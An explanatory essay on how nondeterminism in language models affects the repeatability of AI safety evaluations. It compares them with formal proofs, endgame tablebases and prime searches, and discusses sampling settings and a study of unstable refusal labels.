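# Run-to-Run Variation in AI Systems and What Their Evaluations Can Certify

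## How an AI evaluation becomes evidence, and what it means to repeat one

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system tasks or prompts and scores its output. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes run them to look for dangerous abilities. A run is one execution of the system on one task, from input to scored output. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, but large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, often do not. Engineers call this nondeterminism. A test result for such a system is therefore like a measurement, and anyone who relies on it has to ask how much it would change if someone repeated the test.

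Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model will reproduce a copyrighted passage on request. On Monday the model refuses and she records a pass. On Tuesday she sends the same prompt to the same model, receives the passage, and records a fail. She recorded both results correctly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) reports that one small model, given a prompt of this kind 20 times, refused 10 times, gave a partial or hedged answer 7 times, and complied 3 times. At those rates, two runs would disagree about half the time if only a full refusal counts as a pass, and about a quarter of the time if a partial answer also passes.

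Larsen produced those 20 runs by combining four temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) with five seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator), so some of the variation comes from changing the temperature. Fixing the temperature reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. With five runs per prompt at the highest temperature, the label changed at least once on 12.6% to 23.6% of 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where no random draw takes place, it still changed on 4.9% to 12.0%.

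The copyright example is also close to the worst case. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agree on a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, as were none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen's study is a single-author preprint on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and it leaves open whether much larger models give unstable results as often.

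### From a test result to a safety case

The disagreement matters because test results are now used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and high-rise builders adopted it later, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

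Many safety cases have three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot perform harmful capability X". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the two, explaining why those facts should lead a reader to accept the claim.

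*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has a worked example for hacking. The top claim is that a model lacks capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into narrower claims, describes how an attacker might use the model, and derives proxy tasks from those scenarios. The model's results on these tasks, which stand in for real attacks, are the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, built on "red lines" that the model must not be able to cross, but cautions that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

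Putting Monday's test into this form shows its weakness. The claim is that the model does not reproduce copyrighted text on request, and the evidence is one refusal. The argument has to infer from that refusal that the model generally refuses, and a single run provides almost no support for that inference.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases sometimes skip this step. They note that the hacking template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. They also object to how much weight the field puts on testing at release. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. That criticism seems right, but AI developers have less design evidence to offer. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody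 engineers a model's capabilities line by line; developers discover them after training. Safety cases therefore rely heavily on behavioural tests, and it matters a good deal whether those tests give the same results when repeated.

The assessor, who must accept or reject the safety case, did not watch Monday's test. Rerunning it is the obvious way to check whether the pass came from luck, a quirk of the developer's setup, or a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. Lee and colleagues list reproducibility among the qualities that evidence needs, along with independence, coverage, recency and representativeness. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases do not state such criteria.

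*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes independent replications as uncommon in AI and recommends that safety results stay provisional until other teams have tried to break them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes third-party replication among its grading criteria. One developer got half marks for promising to publish key evaluation materials and consult experts, because it did not promise to let anyone else reproduce the results.

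Rerunning an evaluation takes materials as well as goodwill. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a training method makes a model refuse 99% of jailbreak variants, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. To check the claim, an outsider needs the jailbreak set, the written principles behind the training, the scoring rubric and the model itself. Developers typically withhold the jailbreak set and leave out the rubric.

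### How a language model produces text

To see why a rerun can differ at all, it helps to know how these models write. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the loop:

1. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long.
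2. The model takes the whole sequence and computes one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A high logit marks a token that fits well as the next one.
3. A routine called the decoder uses the scores to choose one token.
4. The decoder appends that token to the sequence, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the longer sequence.

The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

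Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-support agent whose context reads "refund order please". The model has four candidate next tokens, one for each action the agent could take. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. If the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, the agent will look up the order every time. If the decoder allows some randomness, the agent will usually look up the order but sometimes escalate.

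Once two runs produce different tokens, their inputs differ at every later step, because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input. One early difference can therefore change the rest of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of only 20 tokens can take about 10<sup>94</sup> forms.

Hydari and Iqbal think it is imprecise to call the model itself random. Step 2 is arithmetic, so the same tokens, model weights and numerical conditions give the same logits. The deliberate randomness enters at step 3. However, step 2 can also vary in practice because numerical conditions are hard to hold fixed on a busy server.

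### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

There are several words for checking a result by redoing it, and different fields use them differently. Metrology, the science of measurement, defines two of them most carefully. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) quotes these definitions from the 2012 edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. Repeatability is the precision of a measurement (how closely repeated readings agree) when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the readings are taken over a short time. Reproducibility is the precision when those conditions change. Both are matters of degree and are meaningful only when the conditions are stated.

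Computing has used these terms less consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, defines three terms by whether the team and the experimental setup are the same, and in 2020 it swapped the meanings of two of them. As a result, *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments* (2020) and *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), published five months apart, both quote the ACM but give opposite definitions. According to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), the US National Academies instead base their distinction on whether the second study uses the original data and code or collects new data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys the competing definitions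 and proposes its own.

| Definition | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrology vocabulary, 2012 | Same procedure, operators, system, conditions and place | Changed conditions | – |
| ACM, before the 2020 change | Same team, same setup | Different team, different setup | Different team, same setup |
| ACM, since 2020 | Same team, same setup | Different team, same setup | Different team, different setup |
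| US National Academies | – | Same data, code and conditions | Consistent results from new data |
| Gundersen | Same investigators get the same result again | Independent investigators reach the same conclusion | No separate meaning |

The metrologists' pair of repeatability and reproducibility is the most useful for AI evaluations because it treats agreement as something to measure. In plain terms, repeatability is agreement between results that the same team gets with the same setup, and reproducibility is agreement between results from different teams or setups. For example, repeatability covers how closely a team's Monday and Tuesday results agree, and reproducibility covers how closely a government institute's result would match the developer's.

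In November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran a pilot on reproducibility, in which they tested the same model and compared methods. They used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and had to debug code together before they could interpret the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes then listed the pilot's lessons. In the version published by NIST, the US standards agency, the first finding concerns the effect of small methodological differences. Further joint exercises followed in February and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports no later published exercise.

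Rerunning an unchanged evaluation of a language model under random sampling measures how much the result varies from run to run. Gundersen sees little if any value in this weakest form of checking, in which other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, because it only means that someone else pushes a button. That holds for a program that always gives the same answer, but a language model under random sampling can give a different answer each time.

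### Output, score and conclusion

Much of the confusion over repeating AI evaluations arises because "the same result" can mean different things. Gundersen separates the outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome and the interpretation of the analysis, and he counts an experiment as reproduced even if only the interpretation stays the same. In an AI evaluation, these correspond to the output (the text the model produced), the score (the label or percentage the evaluator assigns) and the conclusion (what someone decides based on the score). *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly separates results reproducibility, where the values are statistically similar, from inferential reproducibility, where the conclusions are similar.

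A model's output can change between runs while its score stays the same. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave byte-identical responses across all five of Larsen's runs on only 17.6% of prompts, but its label changed on just 9.2%. On most prompts, then, the wording changed and the label did not. An assessor who required byte-identical outputs would have rejected many stable scores.

The score can also change when the output stays the same. Larsen used a judge, a second model that labels each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Qwen gave five byte-for-byte identical responses to 154 prompts, and on 9 of those prompts the judge did not give all five the same label.

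Swapping the judge matters more. Larsen had two judges label the same 17,520 responses from the model Llama 3.1 8B. One labeled 83.1% of them as refusals, and the other 79.3%. A hypothetical company that releases a model only when at least 80% of its responses are refusals would release this one under the first judge and hold it back under the second, even though the responses are identical. With a 70% threshold, the same difference between the judges would not change the decision.

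In the vocabulary of metrology, repeatability and reproducibility are properties of measurements, not of scores or conclusions, so a strict metrologist would object to calling a conclusion reproducible. The objection is useful because it requires evaluators to state what they measured and how much it varied before they state what they decided. But the claim in a safety case rests on the conclusion, so an assessor also needs to know whether the score could vary enough, under conditions the assessor considers ordinary, to change the decision.

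Gundersen argues that repeating an experiment strengthens belief in its result, but only new and different experiments strengthen belief in the underlying hypothesis. A thousand reruns of the copyright prompt would give a precise estimate of how often the model refuses that prompt, but very little information about prompts the evaluation doesn't include.

### Where the variation comes from

A changed label does not reveal its own cause. Qwen 2.5 7B's label changed on 81 prompts at temperature zero; Larsen could attribute at least 9 of these to the judge alone, and the rest mix the judge's noise with real differences in the model's text. An evaluator who wants to reduce the variation, or only to report it honestly, has to look for it in several places:

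- In sampling, the decoder chooses tokens partly by a random draw, and it does so on purpose.
- Rounding and batching can shift the logits without any random draw, because computers round as they calculate and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same moment.
- An agent, an AI system that acts in a loop and uses what its tools return to choose the next step, works in an environment of web pages, databases and clocks that can change between runs.
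- Wording matters because two prompts that mean the same thing to a person are different token sequences to the model, and so produce different logits.
- The judge, when it is itself a language model, can vary from run to run like any other.
- The served model can change too, since a provider may update it without notice, and Tuesday's test is then a test of something other than Monday's model.

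## What exact rerunning establishes for proofs and chess tablebases

A program that works out whether a number is prime, or whether White can force a win from a given chess position, should return the same answer on every run and every machine. If two runs disagree, at least one of them contains a mistake. Mathematicians and game programmers have relied on such results for decades, and their experience gives a good idea of what an exact rerun can establish.

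### Checking a proof by machine

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but mathematicians realised ten years later that it was wrong. Appel and Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer for the part of the work that was too long for people to do.

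*Formal Proof* (Gonthier, 2008) explains how such a proof reduces infinitely many maps to a finite list. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest of them. Mathematicians first show that this map must contain at least one pattern from a fixed list. They then show that it cannot contain any pattern on the list, because erasing part of the pattern would leave a smaller map with a four-colouring, which they can always rework to fit the original. A 1995 version of the proof lists 633 patterns, and the computer had to consider about 20 million cases for each of the 137 largest.

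Nobody could check those cases by hand, so readers had to trust the code. They could rerun it, but Gonthier considers that weak evidence because it is "blind to the most common cause of 'computer' error: programmer error". A program that mistakenly skips a case will skip it on every run.

In 2000 Gonthier turned to formal proof instead, setting out to prove that part of the 1995 code was correct. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a computer can check it mechanically. He succeeded, but the proof only showed that the code met its specification, which might itself have been wrong. To remove that doubt Gonthier had to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

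Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales and Ferguson proved it in 1998 using long computer calculations. According to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the referees checked many individual assertions, found them essentially correct, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. They never certified the whole proof, which appeared in full only in 2006.

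By then Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to write the entire proof in formal language, mostly in a proof assistant called HOL Light. HOL Light has a lot of code for finding proofs, but only a core of a few hundred lines can create a theorem. The core has three axioms and ten rules. One rule takes a proof that two statements are equivalent and a proof of the first, and returns a proof of the second. A bug outside the core might stop the software from finding a proof, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. A bug in the core could, so logicians have examined the core closely and formally verified it.

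A checker like this gives the same result on any working machine because it only compares symbols. To apply the rule above, it tests whether the first statement of the equivalence is identical to the statement that has been proved separately. It makes no random draws, and no step depends on how a particular processor rounds. Even Flyspeck's numerical work avoided the processor's own floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The team built its own floating-point numbers out of whole numbers inside HOL Light, so that the result of every calculation was itself a theorem. The formal version ran much more slowly than the original C++ code.

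Anyone can repeat the check of the main statement, which takes about five hours on a 2 GHz processor. Replaying a recording of the individual steps takes only about forty minutes, because the recording serves as a certificate and the machine doesn't have to search for the proof. The team also replayed the recording in a second proof assistant, HOL Zero. Verifying a set of several hundred inequalities took the most computing, about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. That October the team repeated the calculation on different machines at Radboud University and got identical results.

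Computers can now check formal proofs much faster than people can read them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and it was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it on his own machine and, according to Portfolio's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026), had seen confirmations from at least three other mathematicians who used different systems. All of them needed only the finished proof and did not have to repeat Alpöge's months of work with Claude, which would be very unlikely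 to go the same way twice.

### Building an endgame table backwards

A chess tablebase is a table of every possible position with a small number of pieces. For each position it records whether the side to move wins, loses or draws if both players play perfectly. Programmers build these tables by retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from the end of the game:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and leave them all unmarked.
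2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if it has legal moves and every one of them leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass changes nothing. Neither side can force a win from the positions still unmarked, so they are draws.

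A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers have to finish the smaller tables first. The order in which the program visits positions does not affect the result, because a position that qualifies for a mark in one pass still qualifies in every later pass.

In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) describe using the same method for checkers. They computed about 13 trillion positions in 18 months, while dealing with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash, network errors and their own operating mistakes. To catch such errors they used checksums, short numbers computed from the data that change if the data change. At least once a month, a file copied over the network failed this test.

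They also checked that each position's value in every finished table agreed with the values of the positions one move away. This took about 40% of the running time. Occasionally a table failed the check even though the logs showed no error.

The team already knew that the consistency test could miss errors. In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice had independently computed all the checkers tables for up to eight pieces. When the two teams compared results, they found a disagreement among the seven-piece positions. The mistake was in the older tables by Schaeffer's team, which had the wrong value for a few thousand positions but had passed every test.

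A table can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose the only legal move in position A leads to position B, and the only legal move in B leads back to A. The game goes round forever, so both positions are draws. If a fault marks A as won and B as lost, both still pass the consistency test, because A has a move to a position that is lost for the opponent and B's only move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. A separate computation would expose the mistake.

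The same kind of comparison is possible in chess, where different teams separately built tablebases such as Nalimov, Lomonosov and Syzygy. It can cover only what the tables have in common, because some store the number of moves to a win and others store only the result. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their own new, larger tables were correct and hoped that someone would repeat the work. They had twice offered to exchange information with another group that was computing those tables, but the group declined both times.

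Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They combined tables for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer with a forward search from the start of the game. They verified all their results and ran consistency checks, and other computations independently confirmed some parts. They also argue that if a position 40 single moves from the start had the wrong value, the chance that this error would change the result for the whole game is vanishingly small. That argument is reasonable for a stray memory fault, which damages one value at random, but less reassuring for a bug, which could make the same mistake in thousands of positions.

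### Exact answers from rounded arithmetic

Flyspeck kept the processor's floating-point arithmetic out of its proofs, but a program that uses it can still give exact answers. One example is the search for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2<sup>p</sup> − 1, such as 7 and 127. Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) have been looking for them since 1996.

GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* describes the Lucas-Lehmer test, the classic way to check whether a candidate 2^p − 1 is prime. The test starts with 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the candidate. The candidate is prime exactly when the result after p − 2 steps is 0. For 127, where p is 7, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0.

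Today's candidates have tens of millions of digits, and the software squares them with floating-point arithmetic because it is fast. It splits the number into pieces, and after each squaring the pieces of the answer are slightly wrong, say 41.98 instead of 42. The true values are always whole numbers, so the program removes the error by rounding each piece to the nearest whole number before the next step. This works as long as the error stays below 0.5, and one of the software's checks is that it never exceeds 0.4.

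The arithmetic inside a language model has no equivalent of that step. Nobody knows in advance that a particular value should be a whole number, so a rounding error in one operation carries into the next.

Rounding wasn't the main danger for GIMPS. In *On the Discovery of the 45th and 46th Known Mersenne Primes*, Woltman and Kurowski call it a common misconception that whole-number arithmetic would be better because it has no rounding errors. Memory corruption and overheating in home computers can spoil either kind of calculation. About 2% of first tests gave wrong results. GIMPS later put the error rate at around 1.5% for tests in which the software reported no serious error and around 50% for those in which it did.

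GIMPS therefore ran every test twice. The server kept the last 64 binary digits of each final value, and GIMPS accepted the result if the two runs matched. If they differed, volunteers ran the test again until two results agreed. Two faulty runs would almost never agree by accident, since 64 binary digits can take about 18 billion billion different values.

The software also guards against some of its own bugs. Before each test it shifts the starting number by a random number of binary digits, and it undoes the shift at the end. The two runs then process different data but should reach the same answer, so a bug in the squaring code is unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice.

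Possible new primes get a stricter check, with different software on different hardware. In October 2024, a test on an Nvidia A100 chip in Dublin indicated that 2<sup>136,279,841</sup> − 1, a number with 41 million digits, was probably prime, and a test on an Nvidia H100 in Texas confirmed it the next day. GIMPS volunteers then confirmed it with several programs on Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors. AI companies run language models on the same Nvidia chips, so the hardware by itself doesn't rule out exact agreement.

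Most candidates no longer need a second full run. Since 2020 the software has been able to produce a proof file with its result, and checking the file takes less than 0.5% of the work of a rerun.

### What a matching rerun can miss

A matching rerun is good evidence against accidental errors and dishonesty. A memory fault in one volunteer's computer will not repeat in another's, and GIMPS gives forged results as one reason for checking twice. Rerunning is less likely to catch a bug in the program, because both runs share it.

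One part of the 1998 proof relied on a Java program to list all the graphs (networks of points and lines) that could describe a counterexample. When the Flyspeck team formalised this part, they found a bug in the program's shortcuts for symmetrical cases. Luckily, the bug had not affected the original proof, but it had left two graphs out of an early draft of the new one. Rerunning the program for that draft would have produced the same incomplete list. Writing a second program from scratch, as Dodgen and Trice did, gives better protection, although two programmers can still misread a rule in the same way.

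A formal proof removes the need to trust the search program, but the checker does not test whether the theorem is the one people care about. If the definitions are wrong, it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Gonthier's first complete result was about hypermaps, abstract structures that stand in for maps, and a reader had to work through definitions in some 5,000 lines of difficult mathematics to be sure of its meaning. He then proved a version about ordinary maps in the plane. Its meaning depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about the real numbers.

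Hales and colleagues also say an auditor should ask whether the right theorem was formalised. They consider their weakest point to be a single statement about graphs, which they proved in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated into HOL Light by hand. To help readers check their definitions, they proved basic facts about them, such as that the square root of a non-negative number, multiplied by itself, gives that number. If a definition were badly wrong, some of these facts would fail.

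For the Riemann proof, the reruns establish that the 17 million lines prove their final statement. People still have to read the definitions to check whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but this is much less work than reading the proof. The proof had no human-readable version when Alpöge announced it, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct.

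The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, was more cautious. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the Associated Press that reaching real understanding would be "long and difficult" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math*).

### What AI evaluations lack

A matching rerun is so informative for proofs, endgame tablebases and primality tests because each has one correct answer, fixed before anyone runs the program, and each result covers every case the claim is about. AI evaluations normally have no such fixed answer and cover only some of the cases their claims are about.

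The rules of chess settle whether a position is a win, even if nobody has worked it out yet. When two runs disagree, one of them is wrong, and a third run can help show which. Larsen's model sometimes refused the copyright prompt and sometimes gave the passage, but none of those runs malfunctioned. Another run would only add an observation, without showing which response was the mistake.

The answer key to a mathematics test gives the right answer to each problem. The evaluator wants to know how often the model finds that answer. This rate can be definite if the model and its settings stay the same, but a single run doesn't show it. Even if engineers could make the model replay its answers bit for bit, they would get the same answers again without learning how often it would otherwise have given different ones.

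The other difference is coverage. An endgame table includes every position with the chosen pieces. The checkers proof covers every reply an opponent could make, though it doesn't need every position in the game. GIMPS also checks every smaller candidate before it officially ranks a Mersenne prime. Its volunteers found 2<sup>77,232,917</sup> − 1 more than seven years before the project could officially call it the 50th, in September 2025. GIMPS explained that they first had to double-check the smaller candidates in case they had missed a prime.

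An evaluation of a language model, by contrast, tests only a sample of the prompts that people could write, and even an exact rerun leaves the rest untested.

In *Checkers is a draw*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, one contributor suggested that a grandmaster could convince himself that checkers is a draw by playing online against the program that solved it. Another objected that the games would show that the program plays extremely well, but not necessarily perfectly. A few tests could settle the matter only if someone rewrote the proof in a special code that spreads any error so widely that a few random checks would probably find it. Nobody has a way to do this for a language model's behaviour, where a failure on one prompt may leave no trace on others.

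## Random sampling, the variation that is put in on purpose

Unlike proof checkers and tablebase programs, language models usually draw tokens at random, because the people who run them want varied text. Hydari and Iqbal note that a decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token can get stuck repeating itself. Random sampling helps to avoid this. How much the answers vary depends on a few settings, the best known of which is temperature.

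### From scores to probabilities

Before it draws a token, the decoder turns the logits, the model's raw scores, into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

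Suppose there are only three candidates, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A's probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The table shows how the probabilities change with temperature. The last column gives the chance that two independent runs choose the same token. At a temperature of 1, this chance is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.51.

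| Temperature | A | B | C | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the gaps between their logits and the temperature. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

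Two runs are less likely to match as the output gets longer. If every token were a choice like the one between A, B and C at T = 1, two runs would produce the same 10 tokens about once in 800 tries and the same 20 tokens about once in 700,000.

Real text is more predictable than that. The end of a long word, for example, is often nearly certain once the beginning is there. But small chances of disagreement add up. Suppose two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step. Over 500 tokens, which is about 375 English words by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, the chance of identical text is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%. With 99.9% agreement at each step, the chance is about 61%.

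### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

A large vocabulary contains many very unlikely tokens, and a decoder that samples from the whole vocabulary will occasionally pick a strange one. Two settings remove the unlikely tokens before sampling.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 at T = 1, C drops out, and A rises to 0.73 and B to 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps A and B, which together have 0.91. With p = 0.6 it keeps only A, so this step is no longer random even though the temperature is still 1.

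Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps few when one token has most of the probability and many when the probability is more spread out. An evaluator who reports the temperature but leaves out these two settings has not fully described the test.

### What a seed fixes

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. The seed determines where its sequence of numbers starts. At each step the decoder lays the candidates' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, takes the generator's next number, also between 0 and 1, and picks the candidate whose segment contains it. At T = 1, A covers 0 to 0.67, B covers 0.67 to 0.91, and C covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 picks B. A second run with the same seed gets the same draw and picks B again.

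Using the same seed is not enough to make two runs match. At T = 0.5, A's stretch of the line reaches 0.87, so the same draw of 0.70 picks A. Hydari and Iqbal list what the two runs must share: the model weights, the software that cuts text into tokens, the decoding code, the context and the state of the generator. The model's arithmetic must also give the same logits both times. If all this holds at one step, both runs choose the same token, append it to the same context and advance their generators by the same amount. The next step then starts from equal conditions too, and so on to the end.

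They demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, running on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Each copy has its own random number generator with the same seed and samples from the 50 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8. Both copies should write the same 40 tokens.

Seeded runs are useful for finding faults. If a developer replaces one component of a system and a seeded test gives a different result, the developer can rule out an unlucky draw as the cause. Seeded runs are much less useful for measuring how a model behaves in general, since seed 42 is no more typical than seed 43.

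### What commercial interfaces still allow

Someone who runs an open model can choose all of these settings. Users of a commercial model get only the controls its provider offers, and providers have been withdrawing them.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older interface, still listed a seed setting, but OpenAI had marked it as deprecated. It had also deprecated the "system fingerprint", a code that lets users see when OpenAI has changed the server configuration. OpenAI recommends its newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a developer on its forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that Responses has no seed setting.

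Setting a seed does not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who keep the seed and every other setting the same, but warns of a small chance that responses differ even when the fingerprint also matches. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, calls some variation in that situation "not uncommon" and adds that longer outputs are generally less deterministic, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, likewise describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

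The temperature setting is disappearing from the most capable models. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they turned off reasoning, the work the model does before it answers. Developers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so outside evaluators can't test the last two at temperature zero.

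Anthropic has made a similar change. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts these settings, but text it generates with non-default values may lack Anthropic's watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Raschka explains that the pattern comes from using a secret key and the preceding tokens to steer the random draw.

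OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. An evaluator who asks for temperature zero there gets the model's usual settings without warning, and could publish a result wrongly labeled "temperature zero".

### How often refusals change

Larsen's refusal study, first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures how sampling affects a safety result. It uses 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Larsen ran each request 20 times on each of four models, five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Top-k and top-p were off, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses.

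The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Larsen's headline range of 18 to 28% comes from the last column. Those figures are higher partly because 20 runs give more chances for a change than five, and partly because they mix four temperatures, which a deployed system would not normally do. The single-temperature columns are closer to what users would see.

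Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label between runs. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average fell to 11.4%, so about one request in nine got full compliance on some runs and something less on others. Counting partial answers as compliance instead gave 17.8%.

### The judge's share

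Some of the changes come from the judge. Larsen ran Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, so the judge was sampling too. That probably helps explain why it gave different labels to identical responses on 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154 requests. For Llama, the same check at temperature zero found only one such request in 643.

Those 9 are a ninth of the label changes that Qwen 2.5 showed at temperature zero, but the judge may have caused a much larger share, because the check covers only the requests with identical responses. If the judge had been equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have changed about 50 labels without any change in the model's text. This estimate is rough, since requests that always get the same response are probably not typical. Larsen could not run the check for Gemma or Qwen 3.

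The rate depends on the judge too. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B, run at temperature zero, label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. By its labels, 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's requests changed at least once, compared with 27.3% by Haiku's. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, but most responses were plain refusals, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62.

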